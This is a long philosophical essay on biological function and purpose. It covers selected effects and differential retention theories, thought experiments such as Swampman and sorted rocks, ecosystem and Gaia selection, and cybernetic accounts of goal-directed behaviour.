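Paul Davies objects that if we define hearts by their function, something that can't pump isn't a heart, and so has no function to fail at. But we can identify a diseased heart by its structure and its descent from earlier hearts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers Davies by adding a condition about structure. Davies and Arno Wouters also doubt that malfunction matters much to biologists when they attribute functions. It matters a great deal in medicine, though, where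 people need to distinguish a diseased organ from one that is merely unusual.

### When a trait's use has changed

These definitions do not specify how far back to look. If feathers first spread through mating displays and only later served for flight, the function of a swallow's wing feathers would be display or flight depending on how far back one looks. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) points out that even the useless eyes of some cavefish could be said to have the function of seeing, because selection favoured them for seeing in the past.

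Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths proposed that a trait's function depends on recent selection, which Godfrey-Smith calls the "modern history" view. On this view, a swallow's wing feathers are for flight if selection for flight has recently preserved them, and its down may be for warmth. It also implies that a cavefish's eyes have lost their old function.

Griffiths tried to define "recent" by asking how long a useless trait would take to decay. Suppose that mutation disables one in 100,000 copies of a gene for eyesight in each generation. If selection did not remove the damaged copies, about half of all copies would no longer work after 69,000 generations. If fish had lived in the dark for several times that long and still had working eyes, selection would probably have been preserving the eyes because they had some use. Geneticists reason the same way when they look for DNA that has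 changed unusually slowly.

Different traits would decay at different rates, so no single number of generations counts as recent. Some critics still find the view too vague to test. But we can apply it by looking for whatever has recently kept alternatives to the trait from spreading.

### Swampman, and a cell without parents

If functions depend on history, then something without a history has no function. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks off and behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson was concerned with language and thought, and he argued that Swampman could not mean anything by its words, since it had never learned them. The case also raises a problem about organs, because Swampman's heart pumps blood as well as Davidson's did,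 but no ancestor's heart played a part in producing it.

Millikan discusses a similar accidental double and accepts that its heart has no proper function. She compares it to fool's gold, which can look like gold even to people who know what the word means. She thinks complex and useful organisation is a reliable sign of function but isn't what gives something a function, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of an acid but isn't what makes something an acid. In the real world, nothing nearly as complex as a human body has arisen without the right kind of history.

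Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, considers a simpler case that is harder to dismiss as science fiction, a living cell that chemists assemble from lifeless molecules. The cell would have a container, a way of storing information and a metabolism, and it would die without the parts that process energy. Those parts seem to have a function, even though the cell has no parents. Nguyen cites a 2016 report by Steen Rasmussen's team, which had made most of the necessary pieces but still lacked DNA that could copy itself effectively.

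One could reply that the chemists' intentions give the parts a function, as a watchmaker's intentions give the parts of a watch theirs. Nguyen answers by imagining that one of the chemists hits her head, comes to believe that the energy-processing parts store information, and then builds the same cell by the same procedure. Those parts still seem to be for processing energy, though she didn't intend them to do that.

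The example shows that we readily judge a part's function by what it does for the cell now, but not that its current effect explains how the part came to be there. On Swampman's first day, his heart is there by chance. Ten years later, its pumping is one reason it is still there, and some philosophers count such self-maintenance as enough for a function. A defender of selected effects has to say that the heart is still useful but has no function.

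A new mutation also has no selected effect, however much it helps the first animal to have it, because it has not yet helped any ancestor. García-Valdecasas and Deacon object to this, but it is less strange if we are asking why things persist. The mutation's usefulness may explain why the animal's descendants still have it, but it does not explain why the mutation first occurred.

### How Harvey could be right

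William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function was to pump blood, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Boorse, Wright and Ernest Nagel all used Harvey's discovery to argue that "function" cannot mean something like "effect favoured by natural selection".

Millikan replies that she isn't trying to say what people mean by the word. She means her definition to be like the discovery that water is H₂O, and people could recognise water before they knew any chemistry. Neander does want to analyse the concept, but only as modern biologists use it, and they know about natural selection.

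García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that on this theory Harvey was merely lucky that what he saw hearts doing matched what had favoured them in the past. But the match was hardly a coincidence, because circulation keeps an animal alive and kept its ancestors alive in the same way. Harvey's observations were therefore also good evidence about the past. Similar observations would be weaker evidence about the past of a trait that had only just acquired its present use.

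### Selection in a lifeless world

Selection among things that reproduce may not be enough for purpose either. The philosopher Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals could undergo natural selection in a world without life. As a crystal grows, irregularities in one layer can repeat in the next, and when it breaks, each piece can continue the pattern. Patterns that make crystals grow or split faster will become more common. But Bedau thought that nothing in such a world would be *for* anything, so a crystal that failed to split would not be malfunctioning.

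Kenneth Schaffner's example is a machine that copies ball bearings. Because of an apparently accidental feature of its design, smooth bearings are more likely to fall into certain gaps, and the machine duplicates those that do. Eventually most of the bearings are smooth. They are smooth because smoothness gets bearings copied, and later bearings inherit it from earlier ones, but Schaffner would not call getting copied the function of smoothness.

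Nguyen considers restricting functions to parts of living things. This would exclude the crystals and the bearings, but it leaves open why life should make the difference. Garson instead requires members of the population to affect one another's access to shared resources. That requirement may not exclude the bearings if a bearing in a gap keeps others out.

Bedau concluded that the crystals have no purpose because nothing is good or bad for them. He held that a purpose must involve something good, as pumping blood is good for an animal, and Nguyen agrees. Anyone who holds this view must specify what the effect is good for. For example, the parasite that causes sleeping sickness keeps changing the proteins on its coat, which hides it from the immune system. This is good for the parasite but harmful to the patient.

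Garson worries that functions would no longer be objective if they depended on people's values. Bedau and Nguyen can answer that some things are good for an organism regardless of what anyone thinks, but then they need an account of that kind of goodness. The crystals and bearings show that past selection is not sufficient for what most people would call a purpose, but they don't show that value is the missing requirement, since they also lack life.

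### When selection is more complicated

Christie and colleagues raise a different objection, that selected effects often explain less than their defenders suppose. They grant that deterring flies would explain zebra stripes if the flies' preferences stayed the same. But suppose the flies evolve to specialise in whichever coat is most common. Stripes would then offer protection while most of the animals the flies feed on were plain, but would attract bites if striped animals became the majority. The main explanation for the stripes would be that they were rare, yet the four conditions would still give deterring flies as their function. Christie and colleagues do not claim that zebras actually evolved this way.

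Their real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds are aggressive and drive black-headed birds from nest holes, but aggression leaves them less time and energy for their young, especially when there are many red-heads to fight. Black-headed birds outnumber red-headed ones by roughly three to one.

A simple model known as the Hawk-Dove game shows how such a mixture can last. Suppose a nest is worth 1 and losing a serious fight costs 4. Two "hawks" fight over the nest and are equally likely to win, so each gets −1.5 on average. A hawk that meets a "dove" gets 1 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 0.5 each. If a proportion *p* of the birds are hawks, the average payoffs are:

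hawk: −1.5*p* + (1 − *p*)

dove: 0.5(1 − *p*)

These are equal when *p* is one quarter, which I have chosen the payoffs to match.

If a tenth of the birds are hawks, hawks average 0.75 and doves 0.45, so hawks increase. If half are hawks, hawks average −0.25 and doves 0.25, so hawks decline.

By the four conditions, the red-heads' aggression has the function of winning nest holes. But this doesn't explain why only a quarter of the birds are red-headed. It also leaves out that, in models of the finch, red-heads collapse without black-heads to sustain the population. And if a population had begun with only red-heads, and black-heads had then spread to three quarters of it, red-heads would have been at a disadvantage the whole time. Their aggression would then have no selected effect, even though selection had determined how common it was.

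Changing weather causes a similar problem. Suppose good and bad years are equally frequent. One type of plant multiplies by 1 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one, while a steadier type multiplies by 0.71 in both. The first type has the higher yearly average, 0.75, but over one good year and one bad year it multiplies by 0.5 and the steadier type by 0.504, so the steadier type slowly takes over. It does better only in bad years, but its success depends on how it does in both. Some annual plants spread their risk in a related way, by producing seeds that germinate in different years.

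The definitions are also vague about how much selection must contribute. In a population of 10,000 animals, an advantage of one part in 100,000 raises a mutation's chance of becoming universal only from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 16,500. If such a mutation did become universal, it would be mostly by luck, but its tiny benefit would still be its function on Griffiths's definition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Okasha replies that the problem may be less severe if evolution usually leads to a stable equilibrium. In the finches, for example, winning nest holes gives red-heads an advantage again when they become rare, which helps explain why they don't disappear. Garson replies that Christie and colleagues expect function to explain the wrong thing, because a selected effect need only be part of the reason a trait is present at all. He points to the ruff, a wading bird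 in which about 1 per cent of males mimic females. These males' unusual features can have functions without explaining why the proportion is 1 per cent.

Christie and colleagues anticipated that defenders might settle for a partial explanation, and warned that this would count too many effects as functions. Doctors have saved lives by listening to hearts, so perhaps thumping would become a function of the heart. That doesn't seem to follow, because thumping would also have to have been selected for. Garson's answer therefore still distinguishes functions from accidents, but it gives up the idea that naming a function tells us why a trait evolved as it did.

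### Accounts that ignore history

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Cummins argued that functions explain how a system does something, and he rejected the assumption that they are meant to explain why a trait is there. We choose a capacity, such as an animal's ability to supply its tissues with oxygen, and break it down into simpler capacities of the parts. Pumping is the heart's function in that analysis, and opening and closing are the functions of its valves.

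This method doesn't require knowing the heart's history. That makes it useful for studying fossils, because researchers can seldom reconstruct the selection that acted on extinct animals but can still work out from a bone's shape what movements it allowed. But the method also applies to things without a purpose. Clouds have the function of producing rain in an analysis of how soil stays moist, and part of a tumour may have a function in an analysis of how cancer kills. A heart with a hole in it that can't circulate enough blood lacks that function, and Cummins accepts that his account has no place for malfunction.

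In *Functions* (1987), Bigelow and Pargetter base a trait's function on future survival instead of past selection. They argue that a trait has a function if it gives its owner a propensity to survive in its natural habitat. That propensity may never be realized, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A useful mutation therefore has a function from the start, and this function can explain why the trait later spreads. It also follows that Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing about evolution.

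This account avoids several objections to selected effects, but a completely failed organ gives its owner no such propensity, so it is hard to say what the organ has failed to do. The account may also still depend on history to define "natural habitat". Stripes do nothing for a zebra in a zoo without flies, and the obvious reason for calling the savannah its natural habitat is that its ancestors lived there.

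Explaining why an outcome has persisted requires the history, because only the history shows whether the proposed effect actually helped to keep the trait in existence. Cummins's account answers a different question, and a propensity concerns what is likely to happen next.

### A purpose that nobody holds

If Caro is right, zebra stripes are for deterring flies, and this would be true even if nobody had ever thought about zebras, no designer had chosen the pattern and no zebra wanted it. Deterring flies is therefore a candidate for an objective purpose, but only for a part of the animal. Garson notes that biologists ask about the function of zebra stripes and never about the function of zebras. The history of the stripes gives no purpose to the whole animal or to the process of selection that produced it.

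Some philosophers deny that a history of selection gives even the stripes a purpose. Ruse holds that purpose requires a designer, and Bedau thinks it requires some good. García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that natural selection is only a passive filter on what organisms already do. They argue that hearts had to pump before selection could favour them, and so would base function on the work an organism does to keep itself alive.

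Someone who thinks selection gives traits purposes can accept that selection is a filter, since a filter can still explain why one kind of heart is common and another is not. The remaining dispute is whether that kind of explanation is enough to show a purpose. Stripes have a purpose if a purpose is an effect that helps explain why a thing is there and that the thing can fail to produce, but not if a purpose must be something that somebody or something is trying to achieve.

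## Deciding whether outlasting is enough without reproduction

In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. Two weeks later only one still does, because the connections have competed and the losers have withdrawn. Like a zebra's stripes, the surviving connection, or *synapse*, is there partly because of something it did. But synapses don't reproduce, and Millikan's definition of function requires a line of copies. On that definition, outlasting its rivals is not enough to give the synapse a function.

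Habits, institutions and forests also last or disappear without reproducing in any obvious way. If outlasting the alternatives can give a thing a function, they might have functions for the same reason that hearts do, but so might rocks, since some rocks outlast others.

### Garson's case against requiring copies

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, defines a trait's function as whatever activity helped it either reproduce more or last longer than its rivals in a population. He uses the term *differential retention* for cases where some members of a group last longer than others because of what they do, without copying themselves. Other writers call this "differential persistence".

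Philosophers accepted the selected effects theory because it distinguishes functions from lucky benefits, lets a function explain why a trait is there, and allows for malfunction. Garson thinks retention does all of this equally well. If a synapse survived because it carried visual information, then carrying that information explains why the synapse is there, and the synapse may later fail to carry it. Since none of these reasons depends on reproduction, he considers it arbitrary to accept the theory for these reasons and still require reproduction. His argument should persuade only those who already accept the selected effects theory.

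He does not think that every strengthened synapse gains a function. Nerve cells that are often active together tend to strengthen their connection, but this is selection only if a rival connection loses. Some of the evidence for such rivalry comes from experiments in the 1960s, when Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Most cells in the visual part of the brain came to respond only to the other eye, and they stayed that way after the deprived eye was open again. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept cells that responded to both. The active connections had apparently displaced the idle ones.

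*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff, 2023) quotes Garson's simplest example, adapted from J. Z. Young. An octopus has a nerve cell that fires whenever the octopus sees a crab. The cell has two equally strong synapses, one leading to attack and the other to retreat, so the octopus is equally likely to do either. It attacks, and the crab hurts it. The pain inhibits the attack synapse, and the next time the octopus sees a crab it will probably retreat. Garson concludes that the other synapse now has the function of causing retreat, because causing retreat is why it prevailed over the attack synapse. If the crab had made a good meal, the attack synapse would have prevailed instead.

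The example has a gap, because the retreat synapse has not yet caused a retreat when the pain comes. It outlasts its rival because of what the rival caused, so causing retreat can't be why it was retained. The example works better if the octopus meets several crabs and sometimes retreats unharmed, since the retreat synapse can then survive because of its own effects.

Millikan can give these synapses a function without changing her definition. A synapse can derive its function from the mechanism that adjusts it, just as the stones in a caddis-fly larva's case derive theirs from the mechanism that put them there. Brains have a mechanism for adjusting synapses because it helped earlier animals fit their behaviour to their circumstances, and it does this through the synapses it keeps. Garson accepts that such derived functions exist, but sees no need for this roundabout explanation when the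 synapse has its own selection history.

### Keeping out the rocks

Justine Kingsbury's counterexample is the hard rocks on a beach, which outlast the soft ones because they resist erosion. If that were enough for a function, a hard rock that crumbled would be malfunctioning. Garson rejects that conclusion because biologists don't talk about rocks that way, and he wants his definition to fit the things they do say have functions. A rock without valuable minerals can disappoint a prospector without malfunctioning.

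His first answer relied on the words "in a population". Members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas a scattered rock erodes at the same rate whatever happens to other rocks. The same condition excludes stars, even though smaller stars last longer than larger ones.

Karen Neander then suggested piling the rocks up, so that the waves grind them together and the hard ones help to wear down the soft ones. Garson responded by requiring each member to interact with many of the others, not just its neighbours. He used John Matthewson's measure of *linkage*, the number of interacting pairs divided by the number of possible pairs. In Garson's example, ten rocks are piled in rows of four, three, two and one. Eighteen of the 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. Linkage is close to 1 for synapses competing for one muscle fibre, since one synapse's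 success means failure for all the rest.

Roloff points out that three rocks that all touch one another have a linkage of exactly 1. Brains can have a much lower linkage. A referee noted that one brain region has about 250,000 cells of the main type, and if each contacts 10,000 others, the linkage is about 0.08. Garson replied that the relevant population is only the few synapses competing for the same target. That is reasonable, but it means we have to know what the members of a population are competing for before we can measure their linkage.

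Other critics imagined cases in which the rocks move. Peter Schulte described a rockfall in which they smash into one another all the way down a mountain. Conley (2020), in a review of Garson's book *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, imagined a machine that shakes them until they wear away. Any rock can then hit any other, so linkage is high. Colombo, reviewing the same book, likewise concluded that the theory implies that rocks have functions unless Garson can find a stricter definition of a population.

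Schulte proposed that members of a population must compete, in the sense that one harms another's chances by doing the same thing that improves its own. A mouse that gets to a food pellet first does this to a slower mouse, but a mouse that falls off a ledge onto another does not. A hard rock in a tumbler doesn't compete with a soft one either, because it gains nothing by grinding the soft one down and wears itself away in the process.

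Garson found this too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others through something it benefits from, yet isn't competing with them. He also saw no reason to leave out cooperation. In 2024 he settled on requiring that members of a population be of the same type, and that their use of some shared resource make it easier or harder for the others to use it. This excludes rocks in a tumbler, which don't use anything. It less clearly excludes the fouled pool, because the animal's use of the water does make it harder for others to drink.

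### A test on ice cream

Ice cream that stays in the freezer too long turns gritty because its small ice crystals shrink while its large ones grow. Water molecules leave the sharply curved surface of a small crystal more easily than the flatter surface of a large one, and some of them freeze onto larger crystals. All the crystals exchange water with the same unfrozen syrup, so water that one takes up is no longer available to the others.

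Ice crystals in ice cream seem to satisfy Garson's requirement. They are of the same type, they draw on a shared resource, and each affects how much the others can get. The large ones last because they take up water, so on his account taking up water should be one of their functions, and a large crystal that shrank should be malfunctioning. But even someone who complained about the ice cream wouldn't fault a crystal for not growing.

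Garson could reply that crystals don't *use* water as animals do. But if using something means needing it to live or to work properly, the definition relies on the kind of idea it was supposed to explain. He could also restrict functions to living things and what they make. This restriction would exclude the crystals, but it would need at least as much justification as the requirement for copies that he called arbitrary.

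The requirement may also exclude cases Garson wants to keep. In the octopus, pain inhibits the attack synapse directly, and the example doesn't depend on the two synapses sharing a resource. The geneticist Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria that have more food than they can eat and divide at different rates. The faster strain becomes more common, which most biologists would call natural selection, but neither strain limits the other. On Garson's 2024 definition, whatever makes the faster strain divide sooner would have no function until the food began to run short.

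### Why sorting builds so little

Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, thinks the rocks do have functions, only uninteresting ones. He considers Garson's condition as arbitrary as the requirement for copies, because biologists don't agree on what a population is and their simplest models of natural selection leave out interactions. Garson answers that interactions are facts about the world, while people choose where to draw boundaries on a map. We could count the wolves of northern Idaho as a population, or those of all North America. His answer is a reason to require some kind of interaction, but it doesn't show that sharing resources is the right kind.

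Bourrat's view has a precedent in the biologist Leigh Van Valen's description of how granite breaks down into grains of different minerals. Feldspar turns to clay, while quartz survives and collects along shores, so most beaches are what is left of granite. Van Valen called this sorting natural selection in the non-living world, which stretches the term to cover things that don't inherit anything.

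To see what sorting by survival can and cannot do, suppose that half of 1,000 rocks are hard, and that 90 per cent of the hard rocks and 50 per cent of the soft ones survive each century.

| Centuries | Hard rocks | Soft rocks | Share that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 450 | 250 | 64% |
| 2 | 405 | 125 | 76% |
| 10 | 174 | 0 or 1 | over 99% |

The ratio of hard to soft rocks rises by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 each century, just as the ratio of dark to pale beetles doubled each generation. But the number of hard rocks never rises. After about 59 centuries we would expect only one hard rock to be left, and it would be no harder than it was at the start.

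Reproduction allows improvements to accumulate. Suppose an organ requires ten separate changes, each of which happens by chance to one individual in 1,000. If nothing copies itself, the chance that a given individual undergoes all ten is 1 in 10³⁰. If individuals reproduce and each change is useful, the first can spread until everyone has it. In a population of 1,000, we can then expect about one individual to acquire the second, and so on. Chance will eliminate many useful changes while they are rare, but the same change can occur again. For this reason, Bourrat thinks it practically impossible for survival alone to produce anything as complex as an eye.

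Bourrat suggests that functions come in degrees, and that a rock's hardness has a function to a much lower degree than a heart does. He would measure the degree by how much selection has changed a group, starting from a general formula called the Price equation. When individuals keep their traits, the equation gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and survival, divided by average survival. For the rocks' first century, the change is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14 percentage points, which takes the hard share from 50 to 64 per cent.

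That is a larger change than the beetles' first generation showed, when the dark share rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Rocks could therefore score higher than many organisms on a measure of this kind. The heart is distinguished by the number of improvements that have accumulated in it, which the size of a shift in one trait doesn't show.

### Whether copying is needed after all

Roloff thinks the rocks give us no reason to treat retention as more than a borderline source of functions. One of his arguments is that retention selects whole individuals rather than single traits, because a rock that survives keeps its colour and shape along with its hardness. But the balls in Sober's toy have no offspring either, and shaking the toy still selects for smallness and not for greenness. We could find out which of a rock's properties matters by comparing how long hard and soft rocks of the same colour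 last on the beach.

Roloff has a better argument about what retention explains. Natural selection can explain how stripes spread through a population and became common among zebras born much later. Retention explains only why a particular rock, which was always hard, is still here. Garson's view makes this difference smaller. He doubts that natural selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes, and thinks it explains only how common stripes are. Sorting also explains how common hard rocks are, but it cannot increase the number of things that have a trait.

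According to Garson, Conley thinks that only a reproduction requirement can exclude such trivial cases. Garson replies that this requirement doesn't exclude them all, since Bedau's clay crystals and Schaffner's ball bearings are copied.

Both Conley and Roloff would explain the functions of synapses as derived ones. This accounts for the difference between the octopus and the beach better than any of Garson's conditions do. The octopus has a mechanism for adjusting synapses that evolved because it made behaviour more successful, and that mechanism can go wrong. Waves have no such function, so nothing has failed if they happen to spare a soft rock. One problem is that if an animal acquired the mechanism through a new mutation, the synapses it kept would have no function at first, however useful they were, but this problem is already familiar from useful mutations in general. If a thing outlasts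 its rivals because of an effect, that is enough for the effect to explain why the thing is still here, but whether it can also fail seems to depend on what retained it.

Harriet Fagerberg also objects that Garson's theory leads to conflicting functions. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things like food and sex. Suppose that experience with cocaine strengthens certain synapses because they lead to more cocaine. According to Garson's theory, the system may then have acquired the function of pursuing cocaine even at the expense of food. In doing so, it would perform the function it acquired through experience while failing to perform the one it evolved to have.

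Garson accepts such conflicts. He says we would not reject a theory of belief for allowing people to hold conflicting beliefs, and that older theories of function have conflicts too. In water striders, for example, selection among individuals may favour sexual aggression that selection among groups opposes. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, as long as we say which history a function comes from. But a doctor who wants to know whether an addicted patient's brain is malfunctioning would get two answers, and would need some other reason to prefer one.

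### Forests that outlast other forests

Frédéric Bouchard has argued that ecosystems can evolve by natural selection without reproducing, if some last longer than others. In that case, a species might have the function of doing whatever helped its forest last. In *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, Dussault and Bouchard (2025) doubt that Garson's theory would allow this.

Garson's 2024 requirement seems to apply only to ecosystems that exist at the same time and compete for the same resource. Dussault and Bouchard can imagine this happening within a large forest. Different trees might dominate different sections, each with its own set of companion species, and one set might gradually take over another's space. But defenders of ecosystem selection usually give examples of one ecosystem following another. Tim Lenton and colleagues, for instance, describe how flowering plants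 and their associated fungi displaced older kinds of forest. If the new species replaced the old ones independently, one at a time, no forest competed with another.

Dussault and Bouchard also think that ecologists are usually asking a different question. Many trees in Samoa depend on fruit-eating bats and birds to spread their seeds. When cyclones and fires struck in the early 1990s, one species of bat declined by 90 per cent and another by less than 10 per cent. Animals that had previously spread fewer of the seeds took over, which helped the forest to regenerate. An ecologist who wants to predict how a forest will cope with a storm needs to know beforehand which species could take over in this way.

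A standby species would have a function on their account as soon as it made the ecosystem more likely to last, whereas on a version of Garson's account it would have none until its contribution had helped explain its presence. Their account is more useful for prediction. But if a species has never been needed, its standby role can't explain why the forest is still there, so the two accounts complement each other more than they compete.

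### One Earth

The Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s, holds that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life. The Earth has no offspring and no known rivals. The University of Kentucky's *Selection Redux* describes the difficulty of explaining how natural selection among individuals could lead to regulation of the whole planet.

Doolittle, who had once criticised the Gaia hypothesis, argued in 2014 that selection through survival alone might make Gaia possible. Lenton and colleagues suggested in 2018 that arrangements of life which upset their own environment would soon collapse, and that new ones would form until one happened to be stable and lasted. But these arrangements follow one another on a single planet, and no two of them need ever have competed for anything, so the process does not satisfy Garson's requirement.

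The survival of life on one planet could still be evidence that something has been regulating it. Suppose that life has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each billion years on a regulated planet and a 50 per cent chance on an unregulated one. Over four billion years, its chances of surviving are about 66 per cent and 6 per cent. If half of all living planets begin regulated, about 91 per cent of those where life survives will be regulated. But if only one in 1,000 begins that way, the figure is about 1 per cent, and nearly all the survivors have been lucky. Nobody knows which starting proportion is closer to the truth, because we have only one planet to look at. Even if organisms do regulate the Earth, that alone wouldn't show that they do it *in order to* keep it habitable.

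### A proposed law of increasing function

In 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law that would cover minerals and stars as well as living things. It concerns *functional information*, a measure of how rare it is to be able to do something. If a fraction *F* of a system's possible configurations can perform a chosen function to at least a given degree, the functional information is

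−log₂ *F* bits.

A task that half of a system's configurations can perform has 1 bit of functional information, and one that only 1 in 1,024 can perform has 10 bits. According to the proposed law, a system's functional information increases when many of its configurations undergo selection for a function.

If half of all possible rocks are hard enough to resist the waves, resisting them has a value of 1 bit. Sorting can leave a beach where almost every rock resists the waves, but it cannot exceed 1 bit if hard and soft are the only kinds. The beach would need a supply of new kinds of rock to reach 10 bits.

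The figure also depends on which function we choose. The same rock has one value for resisting waves and another for skipping across a pond, and we can't use the formula to determine whether either is the rock's purpose. If we choose lasting as the function, the law nearly reduces to the claim that things that last longer become a larger share of what is left.

*Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) presents a more modest version. It treats "selection for function" as a way of describing systems such as tumours and microbial communities, not as a new evolutionary process. It also limits the term to cases where several configurations exist together and can be compared, which rules out the biosphere, although the paper's table of examples includes Gaia.

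Thomas and colleagues agree that lasting longer cannot lead to cumulative change unless something keeps supplying new variants. Reproduction can supply them, but the parts of a system may also produce them by separating and recombining in new ways. Before life began, durable chemical structures might have lasted long enough for some to start copying themselves.

But they consider it equally plausible that the first things to copy themselves were fragile. Suppose a molecule lasts only a day but makes two copies of itself before it breaks down. If nothing limits how many can form, there will be more than a million after 20 days, while 1,000 molecules that last forever without copying themselves will still number 1,000.

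## Disturbing the system to see whether it recovers

Selected effects and differential retention both depend on the past, which is often hard to discover. But we can test some systems without knowing their past. If someone opens a window on a cold day, a room with a working thermostat gets colder, and then the boiler comes on and warms it again. This would happen whoever had made the thermostat, and even if nobody had. Swampman would pass a similar test despite having no history. In a cold room he would shiver, and his body would stay at about 37°C.

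One way to test whether a whole system has a goal is to see whether it still reaches the same end state after something pushes it off course. This doesn't test for the function of a part, though Nagel thought that functions depend on goals. On his view, shivering has a function because it contributes to the goal of keeping the body at a steady temperature.

### Steering by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study purpose in machines and animals by comparing an object's inputs and outputs, without asking what it is made of. They called an object's active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation" in time or space with something else. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by *negative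 feedback*, in which a system's distance from its goal (its error) affects what it does next in a way that reduces the error.

One of their examples is a torpedo that seeks its target. It may steer by the sound of a ship, so that when the ship turns and the sound comes from a new direction, the torpedo turns too. They did not think all machines are like this. A roulette wheel's designer wants it to have no goal. A clock runs in an orderly way but isn't heading for any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can also fire at random, so hitting a target is the user's goal and not the gun's.

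Feedback, like Mayr's programs, doesn't require the future to cause the present, because the torpedo steers by sound that has already reached it.

Fast movements are a harder case. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly to correct its aim on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They could reconcile the two claims by saying that the frog used signals from the fly before it struck. Even so, a puff of wind that moved the fly during the strike would make the frog miss. If the frog then turned and struck again, the hunt would recover from the disturbance even though the first strike did not. The result therefore depends on how much of the behaviour we test.

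Feedback can also make a system miss its goal. Suppose a light-following machine points 8 degrees to the left of the light. If the machine corrects half of its error at each step, the error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. But if each correction is two and a half times the error, the machine swings to 12 degrees on the right, then 18 on the left, then 27 on the right. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to what happens in patients with a damaged cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient still wants to drink, so failing to recover doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

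### Taylor's objection

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected that these definitions let in almost anything. He argued that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, even a perfectly still object "behaves" when things move around it. He also took "correlation" to mean only that two things stand in some relation to each other. On that reading, a runaway lorry would be behaving purposefully, because its engine supplies the energy and it reaches a final condition when it ends up against a wall. Almost any process that ends could count in the same way, with its end state described as its goal after the fact.

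In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. They imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were steering it instead of a person (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*).

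If the man jumps aside, the car turns after him but the lorry carries on into the wall, so requiring feedback excludes the lorry. Taylor's objection therefore works against the broad definition of purposeful behaviour, but is much weaker against the narrower definition of teleological behaviour. The narrower definition also allows a machine's goal to differ from its designer's. Rosenblueth and Wiener noted that a weapon could pursue innocent victims even though its designer never intended it to.

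### Recovery, plasticity and the ball in the bowl

Other philosophers looked for a description of goal-directed behaviour that did not depend on signals from the goal, because there can be no signals from a goal that doesn't exist. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and later Nagel, relied on two properties. *Recovery*, which Nagel and the biologist Daniel McShea call "persistence", is returning to a course toward an end state after a disturbance. *Plasticity* is reaching the same end state from many different starting points or by many routes. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) gives the example of a falcon that reaches its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course if the prey moves.

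Neither property involves a mind or a designer, and we can describe both without using words like "goal". Nagel hoped to use them to explain goal-directedness in purely causal terms. But a ball in a bowl poses a difficulty, because it has both properties. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it still gets there if someone knocks it on the way down.

Nagel tried to exclude the ball by requiring a goal-directed system to have several parts that respond to changes in one another. The variables describing those parts also had to be independent, meaning that we couldn't work out one from another using the laws of nature alone. A room at 15 degrees could have its boiler on or off, and only the thermostat links the temperature to the boiler. But the ball's position on the side of the bowl determines how strongly gravity pulls it back, so the position and the pull count as only one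 variable.

This requirement is hard to apply consistently. While the thermostat is working, the boiler is always on when the room is at 15 degrees, so we have to imagine the thermostat broken to make the two variables independent. If that is fair, we can also imagine the bowl in orbit, where nothing would pull a ball on the bowl's side toward the bottom. Nagel could reply that the thermostat is part of the heating system, while gravity isn't part of the bowl. But then whether the ball has a goal depends on where we draw the boundary of the system.

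### Measuring the two properties

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put aside the question of which systems have goals and measured how strongly some apparently goal-directed systems show the two properties. To measure recovery, they count how many of an entity's moves take it toward the goal (*G*) out of all its moves (*N*). They then correct for *R*, the chance that a random move would be toward the goal:

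recovery = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

An entity that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that always moves toward the goal scores 1. The experimenter doesn't have to push the entity off course, because the formula doesn't depend on how the entity got where it is.

One way to measure plasticity is to plot the length of the entity's path to the goal against its starting distance from the goal, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by the line's slope. Plasticity is 1 if starting a centimetre further away adds one centimetre to the path, and 0.5 if it adds two.

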